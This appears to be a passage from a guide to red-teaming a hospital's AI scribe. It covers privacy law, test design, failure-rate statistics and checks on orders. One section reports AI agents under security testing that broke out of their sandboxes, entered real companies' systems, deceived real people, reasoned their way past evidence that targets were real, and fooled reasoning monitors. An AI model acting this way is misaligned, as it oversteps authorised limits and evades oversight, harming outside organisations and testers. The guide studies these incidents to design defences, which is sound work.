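### What testers may see of real patients

Health privacy law largely does not apply to a test that uses only invented patients. Real data tend to enter a test by accident, or because testers find invented consultations too tidy and ask for real ones.

HIPAA, the main health privacy law in the United States, applies to hospitals and other providers, insurers, and the firms that handle patient information for them. A hospital can use patient information for its own operations, including quality improvement, without asking each patient. Testing its AI scribe arguably counts as one of these uses, but the hospital must still limit testers to the minimum information they need. An outside testing firm that will handle patient information has to sign a business associate agreement, a contract that binds it to protect the data. Signing one is sensible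 even if the test uses invented patients, in case a real record turns up.

HIPAA doesn't restrict records once a hospital has properly de-identified them. One way to do this is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates, as long as the hospital doesn't know of any way that the rest could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Consultations are difficult to de-identify because patients can reveal who they are indirectly, for example by mentioning that their brother is the mayor. Voice prints are also on the list of identifiers, so bleeping out names and other details in a recording may not be enough.

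The EU's data protection law, GDPR, is stricter about partly disguised records, and the UK has a very similar law. If a hospital replaces names with codes but keeps the key, it must still treat the records as personal data. Using health data requires a special legal ground as well as the ordinary one. A hospital that wants to test on thousands of real records must usually assess the privacy risks in writing first and have a data-processing contract with any firm that does the testing for it.

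#### If real records are exposed

If a tester finds that an overnight update has filled the staging copy with real patient records, she reports it. IT then takes the copy offline and uses the access logs to work out whose records it held and who opened them. The testers also have to check their own screenshots and prompts, because deleting the staging copy won't remove patient data from logs on their laptops or at the model provider.

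Under HIPAA, the hospital must presume that improper access is a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. It considers how sensitive the information was, who received it, whether anyone viewed it and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. An exception applies when someone working under the hospital's authority opens a record by accident, in good faith and within the scope of that authority, provided the information goes no further. The tester has a better claim to this exception if the authorisation includes instructions for accidental access and she follows them.

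If a test exposes patient data and the incident counts as a breach under HIPAA, the hospital must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovering it. The hospital must also report a breach affecting 500 or more people to the federal government by the same deadline. Under GDPR, a hospital has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It must also tell patients if the risk to them is high. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the 72 hours to 96, so a hospital should check which deadline is in force. Under either law, the privacy officer should decide whether the incident must be reported, because a tester who caused the exposure has a reason to think it minor.

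### Tests that deceive clinicians

Doctors who know they are being tested read more carefully. If the clinic wants to know whether a tired doctor would notice a daily methotrexate order on a Friday afternoon, warning her first will lead it to overestimate her chance of noticing.

Deceiving clinicians in a test can be justified, but only with invented patients. Clinicians can also agree to it in general terms beforehand. For example, the clinic might tell its doctors that some practice sessions over the next three months will include faulty drafts, without saying which sessions or what kind of fault. This makes the test slightly less realistic, but the doctors can't fairly complain that they were tricked.

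Whether the test needs ethics review depends largely on its purpose. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A clinic that only wants to fix its own AI scribe is usually doing quality improvement, which doesn't need review by an institutional review board (the US equivalent of a research ethics committee). If the clinic plans to publish how often doctors miss errors in the scribe's notes, the project is probably research and the doctors are its subjects, even though no patient takes part. The board can waive the requirement for their consent if the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise. It will often expect the researchers to explain any deception to the doctors afterwards. If the AI is a medical device, the FDA's rules on clinical investigations may also apply.

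In the UK, research on NHS staff in their professional roles doesn't normally need review by an NHS ethics committee, but universities usually require their own ethics review. Researchers should ask before they test because committees generally don't approve studies retrospectively.

People can feel wronged by a test even when it has formal clearance. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux, the operating system, to see whether they would notice. The university's review board had decided that this wasn't human research. The volunteers were furious when they found out, and in April 2021 a senior maintainer banned contributions from the whole university. Nurses who have chased a staged alert on a busy shift might react similarly. It is therefore worth asking someone outside the test team to review any deception, even if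 the law doesn't require it. The testers should tell staff the same day what they did, and should not give managers the names of those involved, or staff will treat the next test as a disciplinary trap.

### When the tester is an AI agent

Unlike a human tester, an AI agent that ignores the authorisation cannot lose its job or be taken to court. It can also work through the night on many systems at once.

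In 2026, four leading AI developers confirmed that models under test had entered real outside systems. OpenAI (2026) announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents nine days later. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reported Meta's confirmation in August. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

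The Hugging Face agents had broken out of a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw. Most of the other incidents had the simpler cause of a misconfiguration that left internet access open in the test environment of Irregular, a testing company that worked with all four developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Sabin's source said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A hospital and an outside testing firm could easily make the same mistake if each assumes that the other has checked the firewall.

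#### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's assessment from September 2026 covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real third-party systems. In each, the company had given the model a standard security exercise, finding a piece of hidden information on a fictional target. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems were in scope. Single runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

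Anthropic studied three of the incidents closely, and the models responded differently to evidence that they had reached real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. An internal research model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same test.

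The incidents caused real but limited harm. Anthropic's first report on them, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it found signs of internet access, and told the three affected organisations four days later. The two it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

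In that July report, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been working from false information. By September it also blamed the models, for reading evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for pursuing a narrow task recklessly. Both explanations offer a hospital the same lesson, that the open connection made the incidents possible and the models' judgement didn't prevent them.

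#### Why a written limit is not enough

Better instructions from Anthropic would probably have helped. When the company reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks testing partners to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may be wrong.

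But agents can act outside a written scope. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise 122 times in July 2026 with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at deceiving real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI (2026) notes that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope.

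These instructions were incomplete because they didn't explain how the agents could use the internet, but every scope is incomplete somewhere. A human tester who reaches a gap will often stop and ask, while these agents sometimes treated it as permission. Newer models seem to be better but not reliable. In simulations that recreated parts of the incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

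A written limit doesn't bind a software agent unless the network enforces it. Suppose the clinic asks an agent to check whether altered letters can change the scribe's orders, and tells it to use only the staging pharmacy. If the staging pharmacy is offline, the agent can't finish the task as intended and may look for another pharmacy. The main safeguard should be that no connection to the live pharmacy exists, with the wording of the prompt as a second line of defence. Anthropic advises testers to confirm beforehand that a task is solvable, because agents are more likely to go outside the scope when it isn't.

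#### Applying this in a hospital

Anthropic advises its partners to run security tests with no internet access by default, apart from a connection to the model itself, and to check this before every evaluation. In a hospital, the network team should check from inside the agent's environment by trying to reach the live record, the pharmacy and an ordinary website. All three attempts should fail. A check from the previous week isn't enough, because someone may have since opened a connection to install an update.

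Before the real test, partners should also have the model try to escape its environment under close supervision, ideally inside a second closed environment. A hospital should not attempt this on its own, but it can ask the testing firm for the results.

A live monitor should watch each run and end it if the agent leaves its scope. AISI had no such monitor. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. The monitor needs to watch network activity as well as the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic tried out new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

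The clinic's authorisation allows testing from 9 am to 5 pm, but a 34-hour run would continue overnight with nobody watching. The network team can set the agent's access to end at 5 pm.

Developers often switch off some of a model's safeguards during security testing to measure what it can do without them. After Meta's incident, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask the company how it authorises this. A hospital needs to know whether the scribe is safe and rarely needs to know how dangerous the testing agent could be, so it can normally leave the agent's safeguards on. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. If safeguards make the agent refuse part of an authorised test, a human tester can do that part. Switching the safeguards off should require a separate signature.

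Even a network block can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face case. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is a good reason to keep the staging copy on separate equipment without real patient data, so that an agent that escapes its own environment would still have to break into another system to reach live records.

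#### When a health service is the outside system

Someone else's test can also affect a health service. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a public website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister said there was no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

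Whether this was a break-in is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the site's own code had sent visitors to an entry point that needed no login. But in an email that ministers later released, OpenAI told the agency that runs the site that the model had found a way to make the server run its instructions. Neither side had published the agent's logs when Martin wrote, so outsiders couldn't settle the question.

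Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August and emailed a public inbox about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September, but the agency didn't notify Australia's cyber intelligence service until 15 September. A hospital can't make an AI company report sooner, but it can publish an address for security reports and make sure that whoever reads them knows whom to phone.

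## Running the tests and reading the failure rates

The rheumatology clinic has its list of hazards, signed permission and a staging copy that can't reach the live pharmacy, so its testers can start. Running the tests is mostly repetitive, and interpreting the results is harder. Published failure rates for medical AI range from about 3% to 94%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers chose their cases and graded the answers.

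### Writing the cases

A clinical red team needs people who understand how care and models go wrong. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a workshop where every table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. The clinicians brought ethically awkward situations from practice, and the technical participants knew which kinds of prompt tended to test a model's limits. For the scribe, the pharmacist is probably the most useful person on the methotrexate cases, and a receptionist may know best how staff end up opening the wrong record.

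The team bases its test cases on the hazards already in scope. Each case needs an invented patient, a script, and a description of what counts as a safe or unsafe draft. The team should write this description before anyone sees the output, because graders tend to forgive a draft that reads well. For methotrexate, the team might write that the order must be weekly, that a daily order is a severe failure, and that a blank frequency is also a failure, even if the doctor would probably notice it.

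It helps to change one thing at a time. In the first script the patient says "once a week". In the next she says "on Mondays", and in another she mentions her daily folic acid in the same sentence. If the testers also add background noise and a second speaker, they won't know which change caused the error.

Cases should also be believable. The ChatGPT workshop asked participants not to use instructions that would never occur in real care, such as telling the model that it is a racist doctor. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of earlier tests, lists some studies that involved clinicians only in designing the cases and others that involved them only in assessing the answers.

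Some of the clinic's cases will be ordinary consultations and others will be deliberate attempts to cause an error. The team should label each case as one or the other and calculate a separate failure rate for each type.

A supplier that has seen the cases can adjust its product to pass them. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) released 30% of the cases in *First, do NOHARM*, a test of the medical advice that models give, and kept the rest private. To learn what cheating would look like, they built two systems with access to them. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the study showed this pattern. The clinic could hold back some of its scripts in the same way and run them alongside the original cases when the supplier reports a fix.

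### How many times to run each case

A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same recording can produce a correct draft in one run and a dangerous one in the next. Suppose the scribe turns weekly methotrexate into a daily order in 2% of the runs of one script. A tester who runs the script once has a 98% chance of missing the error.

If a fault occurs in 2% of runs, the chance that 50 runs are all correct is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the testers have about a 64% chance of seeing the fault at least once. They would need 149 runs for a 95% chance, or about 30,000 if the fault occurred once in 10,000 runs.

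Instead of having an actor perform a consultation 149 times, the team can record each script once and replay it. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so each should start in a new session with the same version of the scribe. If the software stores its first answer and returns it whenever it receives the same recording, 50 runs count as only one. Each recording also tests only one voice, so the team still needs several speakers.

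Researchers often lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to make their results easier to reproduce. The clinic should test at the temperature the supplier will use in live use, because patients will be exposed to that random variation.

How a team combines repeated answers also matters. Pan and colleagues tested whether details such as a patient's ethnicity changed a model's recommendation. They asked each question five times before and after changing these details and compared the most common answers. This suits their purpose because it filters out some of the random variation, but it would be a poor way to look for a rare danger. If a daily methotrexate order appears in 2% of runs, it will be the majority answer in only about one in 13,000 sets of five runs. A patient gets a single answer, so for safety the clinic should count every run that fails.

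A rule for passing cases to experts can also hide rare failures. While checking training material for a medical AI, Ding, Bian and colleagues (*SafeMed-R1*, 2026) had a model re-answer questions up to five times and sent a question to experts if all five attempts failed. That's a reasonable way to find faulty questions, but in a safety test, one failure in five attempts should be enough to send a case to experts.

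### Grading severity and settling disagreements

Graders ask what could happen to the patient if somebody followed the output. They should not consider whether a doctor or pharmacist would catch the error, which needs separate tests. Otherwise a grader may excuse a lethal order by assuming someone would have caught it.

For each of 100 consultations, Wu and colleagues listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that doing it could. Actions rated 4 to 6 are debatable, and neither including nor omitting them counts as harm when a model is graded.

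With this scale, graders can count what an answer leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. Omissions are easy to overlook because a well-written answer that never mentions an urgent test still looks good. In the scribe's case, a daily methotrexate order is an error of commission, a penicillin allergy missing from the allergy list is an error of omission, and either can kill a patient.

Graders also shouldn't know whose work they are reading. Ding and colleagues had two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist rate answers to 30 medication-safety cases. The answers came from the AI and from junior doctors, and the graders saw them without names and in random order.

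Specialists disagree, so the team needs a rule for settling disagreements before grading starts. At the ChatGPT workshop, two reviewers read each response and a third broke ties. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians called it severe, and otherwise moved it down a level. If two physicians say "severe" and one says "moderate", the error is moderate under their rule but severe under a majority vote.

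The strict rule prevents one pessimistic grader from distorting a published ranking. A hospital has more reason to worry about missing a severe error, so it should investigate any error that even one qualified grader calls severe. It should also keep the original ratings so that others can recalculate the results under a different rule.

Simple agreement between graders can sound better than it is. If two graders each pass 95% of drafts at random, they will agree about 90% of the time by luck. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

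κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If these two graders agree on 95% of drafts, their kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. They probably need to discuss what they mean by an unsafe draft before they grade any more.

### When a model may act as grader

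Running 20 scripts 50 times each produces 1,000 drafts, far more than the clinic's pharmacist has time to read. Most recent studies use a language model for at least some of the grading.

Grading with a model works best when clinicians have already made the medical judgement. In Wu and colleagues' study, the model grader only had to decide which of the listed actions an answer recommended, and physicians' ratings determined the harm. On 1,410 such decisions, the grader agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as the physicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.78).

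More open-ended grading is less reliable. Pan and colleagues built a detector for hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements and related errors. The version built on OpenAI's models agreed with physicians at a kappa of 0.64, but the version built on Anthropic's Claude reached only 0.37. Changing the grader could therefore change a study's reported hallucination rate even if the answers stayed the same.

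Model graders may also give too much weight to tone. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the first scores and human reviewers checked 760 responses, about 10% of the total. Most of their corrections involved dangerous situations such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to give too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step.

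GPT-5 was both the grader and one of the models tested, and it came second. This doesn't show that it favoured itself, but a different grader would have removed the doubt. Wu and colleagues did use other graders, and found that those built on Claude and Google's Gemini still rated OpenAI's models highest.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a panel of models instead of a single model. Disagreement within the panel could be a useful sign that a human should review the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on similar text may all fail to flag the same missing blood test.

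A clinic can reasonably use a model grader if clinicians write the criteria and first check the grader on a sample that includes plenty of known failures. In an ordinary sample where 2% of drafts are unsafe, a grader that passes everything is 98% accurate but catches no unsafe drafts. Once grading starts, clinicians should read every draft the grader marks as severe, and a random selection of those it passes to look for failures it missed.

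If researchers know how often a grader is wrong, they can correct the overall failure rate. Pan and colleagues' detector flagged hallucinations in about 67% of answers, averaged over 15 models. In earlier checks, it caught about 83% of real hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 20% of good answers. The corrected rate is (0.666 − 0.20) ÷ (0.83 − 0.20), or about 74%, which matches the paper's headline figure. The correction can't identify which answers the detector got wrong, so it is little help to a clinic that wants to fix particular faults.

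### Failures on realistic questions

The ChatGPT workshop tested models from 2023 and 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It ran 376 prompts through four versions of ChatGPT, and reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate. This broad category included false statements, privacy breaches, stereotypes and even some answers that were longer than the user had asked for. Reviewers flagged 71 responses, less than 5% of the total, as unsafe.

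The workshop also found that a newer model isn't safer on every question. The share of inappropriate responses fell from 25.8% for GPT-3.5 to 16.5% for GPT-4, but was 20.4% for the later GPT-4o. On 81 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer and at least one newer version did not. Each version answered each prompt only once, so some of these reversals may be chance, but they are a good reason to rerun old cases after an update.

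NOHARM is more recent and closer to medical practice. Its cases come from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The researchers changed details so nobody could identify the patients, and kept ten cases from each of ten specialties. They also made ten variants of every case by adding or changing facts that shouldn't affect the advice.

The latest version of the study covers 20 general models and four medical tools that look up reference material before they answer. Their advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Most of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary system that recommends doing nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, so every real system was safer than inaction on these questions.

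These figures have changed since the study first appeared in December 2025. The first version covered 31 models, and its rates of potential severe harm were as high as 22.2% for the models and about 29% for doing nothing. Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous since then, so the rise to 37% must come from a change in how the researchers defined or scored it. Anyone who quotes a NOHARM figure should say which version it comes from.

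The rates also depend on how the researchers asked for advice and how strictly they graded it. General models did best when the instructions asked for a complete plan, while many of the medical tools did better without those instructions. The model grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. A doctor might read "treat as a urinary infection" and order the urine test, but the grader could mark the test as missing.

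*No-Harm-Jury* reports that another study, by Draelos and colleagues, found unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions, depending on the model. That range overlaps with NOHARM's, but the questions came from a different kind of user and the researchers used their own definition of "unsafe".

### Failures under pressure

Failure rates rise when testers are trying to cause failures, though how far depends on the method.

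*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework*, presented at a workshop in March 2026, tested eleven models on 690 scenarios, chosen at random from 1,500 invented ones that three clinicians had prepared. Some scenarios had conflicting details, missing context or a change in the patient's background. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 on a seven-part rubric.

Average scores ranged from 0.791 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for a system called X-BAI. Three models scored zero on at least one scenario, including Claude Opus 4.1, whose average of 0.973 was among the highest. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* argues that worst scores and variation between answers are better guides to safety than averages. This is a good argument for hospitals, because a model's excellent answers about billing don't make up for a bad answer to a patient with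 chest pain.

Worst scores also have a weakness, because they can fall but never rise as testers add cases. A model will usually look worse on this measure after 690 scenarios than after 50, so comparing two models is fair only if both face the same cases.

All nine authors work for John Snow Labs, a vendor, and the paper lists X-BAI, the winner, without naming its maker. A hospital that sees this ranking in a sales presentation should ask who makes each product and whether the testers had a stake in the result.

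Pan and colleagues put much more pressure on the models. Their paper appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026, though the models date from 2024 and 2025. In the best-known part of the study, they gave each model questions from the MedQA exam and kept 100 that it had answered correctly. An AI agent then altered each question, for example by adding distracting or misleading details, and kept trying different changes until the model failed or five rounds had passed.

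About 94% of the initially correct answers failed at some point. The most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, still failed on 69% of its questions. This is good evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee a stable answer. However, a question counted as a failure whether the model failed on the first change or only on the fifth. Some of the altered questions were also invalid. Two physicians checked samples of the types of change that needed checking and found 86% to 97% of the questions valid, depending on the type. In the remainder, the model's "wrong" answer may have been defensible.

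The researchers also tested the six best-performing models on more realistic, open-ended health questions. They chose a requirement that a model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and altered the question once to try to make the model fail it. This worked about 76% of the time on average.

The privacy results are in some ways more worrying, because the models failed without any pressure. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that a busy clinician might make without realising that they would breach privacy law. The models complied with 86% of them on average. An instruction to follow privacy law reduced this to 67%, so a hospital could hardly rely on it as a safeguard.

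The University of Virginia article *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, October 2026) reports a similar result for safety instructions in general. The researchers tested 16 models on MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to errors or manipulation. All 16 did worse on MedGuard than on ordinary tests of medical knowledge, and telling the models to behave safely brought only small and inconsistent improvements.

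Five medical professionals answered 200 of the MedGuard questions and, on average, did better than the four models chosen for comparison. Five is a small sample, and the models may not be the ones a hospital would buy today. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the project's earlier preprint, dates from November 2024, so the basic design is at least two years old.

*Artificial intelligence in orthopedics* notes that medical models can also be susceptible to prompt injection. Testers should report the results of prompt injection tests separately from failures on honest questions.

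### Answers that change with the patient's identity

Pan and colleagues report in their abstract that cues in the question changed recommendations in 81% of fairness tests. These cues were suggestions such as a senior colleague's opinion or a memorable recent case, so the figure is not the rate at which models treated patients differently because of race or income. Changing the patient's identity altered the recommendation in 24% of tests, and changing the patient's language or emotional tone had about the same effect.

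Even 24% is a lot if the medical facts are the same. At the ChatGPT workshop, models' plans for patients who had fallen included pain relief for White patients but not for Black patients. A doctor who saw only one of those plans might not notice anything wrong, so testers need matched pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's background.

MedGuard used this approach in 100 of its questions, half about the risk of death and half about the cost of care. A model did well if its prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. The average score for race was 0.11, the lowest in the benchmark, and no model scored above 0.5.

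A model may give a slightly different estimate each time it is asked about the same patient, so this result, though poor, doesn't show that models discriminate in 89% of cases. To separate bias from random variation, testers should also repeat the unchanged case and see how often the prediction moves. They should also check the direction of the changes, because a model that consistently underestimates the risk for Black patients is dangerous in a different way from one whose estimates vary unpredictably.

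### Why these rates can't be compared

It is tempting to put the figures side by side and conclude that NOHARM's models are safer than Pan and colleagues'. The studies were counting different things:

| Study | Cases | Who or what graded the answers | Result | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* | 376 prompts written to expose flaws | Two medical students, with a third for ties | 20.1% | Responses with any kind of flaw |
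| Wu and colleagues, latest version | 100 consultations based on real ones, plus 1,000 variants | A model applying physicians' ratings | 2.9% to 24.6% | Cases with potential for severe harm |
| *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* | 690 invented scenarios | GPT-5, with human checks on about 10% | 0.791 to 0.984 | Average points on a rubric |
| Pan and colleagues, exam questions | Questions that the model had first answered correctly | The answer key to the altered question | 94% | Correct answers that an attacker could overturn within five rounds |
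| UVA Research News, race equity | Matched cases that differ in the patient's background | Whether the prediction stayed the same | 0.11 | Consistency, where a higher score is better |

The choice of cases probably affects the failure rate most. For their hallucination test, Pan and colleagues used 131 prompts that had caused errors in older models every time, so it would be surprising if newer models did well on them. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting 74% doesn't show how often a model hallucinates when a patient asks an ordinary question about hay fever.

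Grading also differs between studies. A long answer with no medical error could be graded inappropriate at the ChatGPT workshop but harmless in NOHARM. An answer that one physician in three objected to might count as severe in one study and moderate in another.

These percentages measure failures in tests, not harm to patients. Wu and colleagues state that their figures describe the chosen cases under their scoring rules, and are not rates of events in real care. To estimate injuries from these failure rates, one would also need to know how often the situation arises, whether anything stops the error, and what happens to the patient if nothing does.

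How often a situation arises can matter as much as the failure rate. Suppose one note in 50 involves methotrexate and the scribe gets the dosing frequency wrong in 2% of those. If the hospital's doctors use it for 1,000 notes a day, it will produce a wrong order about every two and a half days, before any checks. If only one note in 5,000 involves the drug, the same fault will produce a wrong order about every eight months. The red team can measure the 2%, but it needs the hospital's prescribing records to know how often the drug comes up.

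The studies also mostly tested models without the safeguards of a finished product. The clinic's ordering system rejects some unusual doses, and a supplier may block certain answers. But a product can also add faults. For example, the ordering screen fills in "daily" when the frequency is blank. The finished scribe's failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than its model's.

Also, no human reviewed the model's answers before they were scored. In a randomised study that is part of NOHARM, 101 physicians wrote plans for patients with and without help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but they left out many of the model's suitable suggestions. A doctor and a model working together can have a failure rate that neither of their separate scores would predict, and whether the doctor catches the model's mistakes has to be tested separately.

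Comparisons are much safer within a single test. If the clinic runs the same scripts on two versions of the scribe, with the same settings and graders, a fall from 12 failures in 500 runs to 2 is decent evidence that the supplier's fix helped, though only on those scripts.

### What no failures can show

Even if the testers find no severe failures, the true rate could be above zero, and there is a simple way to calculate how high it could be.

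If the scribe fails severely in a proportion p of consultations, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent consultations is (1 − p)^300. The upper bound is the value of p above which this chance is less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 0.00994, or about 1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of cases, and 3 ÷ 300 also gives 1%.

Even with no severe failures in 300 tests, the severe failure rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean nearly ten severe errors a day at 1,000 notes a day. To bring the upper bound on that rate down to one in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 cases without a severe failure.

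Grading errors weaken the result further. If the graders miss a fifth of severe failures, 300 cases graded clean provide only about as much evidence as 240 graded without error, and the upper bound on the severe failure rate rises to 1.25%.

The calculation also requires the cases to be independent and representative, conditions that red-team cases rarely meet. Cases are independent if, once the overall failure rate is known, the result of one gives no information about the result of another. To be representative, they must in practice be a random sample of the consultations in which the clinic will use the scribe.

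Results for variants of the same case are not independent. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.85 among variants of the same NOHARM case. With 11 forms of each case, a standard correction divides the 1,100 items by 1 + 10 × the correlation, which makes them equivalent to about 183 independent cases at the lower correlation or 116 at the higher one. If a system made no severe errors on all 1,100, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the severe error rate of 0.3% if the items were treated as independent, but roughly 1.6% to 2.6% after the correction. Similarly, if the clinic runs six scripts 50 times each, its 300 drafts cover only six consultations.

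Testers choose adversarial cases because they expect them to cause problems, so these cases contain far more confusing medicine lists and interrupted sentences than an ordinary clinic would produce. A system that fails 10% of them may fail much less often in daily use.

Testers don't know which cases are difficult for the scribe and can only write cases they have thought of, so a clean result on cases they consider difficult is not better evidence of safety than a clean result on ordinary ones. They may spend a week on noisy recordings and never try a patient who refers to methotrexate by a brand name, which could be the input that fails every time. A random sample would include such patients about as often as the clinic sees them.

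A failure rate is also of little use for judging the risk from deliberate attacks, since an attacker can keep reusing the one input that works. Testers often choose each attempt based on the last answer, so their attempts aren't independent.

The clinic therefore needs two separate results. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, it could draw 300 past consultations at random, from different patients and several doctors, and have actors perform disguised versions. It would report the number of severe failures with the upper bound and the version of the scribe, since the count starts again when the model changes. For the adversarial cases, it would list each failure, how often it recurred and how severe the graders judged it. One order for daily methotrexate in 149 runs belongs on that list, and the supplier needs to explain it however low the rate.

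## Testing detection and control

Even after 300 clean consultations, the rheumatology clinic can't rule out severe errors by its scribe. It therefore also needs to know what happens after the scribe writes a dangerous draft, and there is a good argument for making this the main focus of the test.

### The case for starting after the error

Fixing a model failure often blocks only one of the inputs that cause it. If the scribe turns "on Mondays" into a daily methotrexate order, the supplier may fix that phrase while "Mondays only" still fails, and nobody can list everything a patient might say. When Pan and colleagues let an AI agent keep altering exam questions, it overturned almost all of the models' correct answers. A rule in the ordering system that refuses daily methotrexate for arthritis would work for any wording, because it checks the order rather than the conversation. It would also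 stop the same order if it came from a doctored letter.

Controls are also easier to measure. To show that severe failures occur in fewer than one consultation in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 consultations without a severe failure. To test the controls, it can write dangerous orders itself. If the controls stop all 60 orders in a test, the rule of three puts the share they miss at no more than 5% for orders of that kind.

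The harm to patients depends on both the model and the checks:

dangerous orders reaching patients = dangerous orders produced × share that the checks miss

If one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous order and the checks miss a tenth of them, a dangerous order reaches a patient from one note in 10,000. Halving either the rate of dangerous orders or the share that the checks miss would halve the number that reach patients.

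One objection to testing detection is that a hospital with good monitoring may stop caring how often the AI makes errors. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes, reports that the usual reassurance is that a clinician signs every note. A supplier can say this however bad the notes are. A bad scribe also weakens the checks, because a pharmacist who has to correct 40 orders in a morning will read the next one less carefully.

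Security testers would add that nobody knows whether a control works until somebody has tried hard to get past it. A planning group tends to invent errors that the control's designers also thought of, such as a dose ten times too high. It may take a determined attacker to find an error they missed, such as a normal dose at the wrong frequency.

Both objections are sound, but they are reasons to attack the model as well as the controls, not the model alone. The testers can break the scribe first and then use its worst drafts to test everything downstream. The hospital can also set a failure rate above which it rejects the scribe, regardless of the checks around it. The argument for testing the controls is much weaker for a patient chatbot, because almost nothing checks its answers before they reach the patient. Testers still have to put most of their effort into the model there.

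### The controls in the clinic

The most dependable controls work without anyone having to pay attention. For example, the hospital can give the scribe's account permission to propose orders but not to send them. Testers check this by trying to send an order from that account, which should fail. Instructing the model not to send orders is a much weaker control, as the AI agents that ignored their written scope showed.

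The ordering system then checks each accepted order against the patient's record and a drug database. These checks are fast and unaffected by fatigue, but they miss allergies that were never entered in the allergy list.

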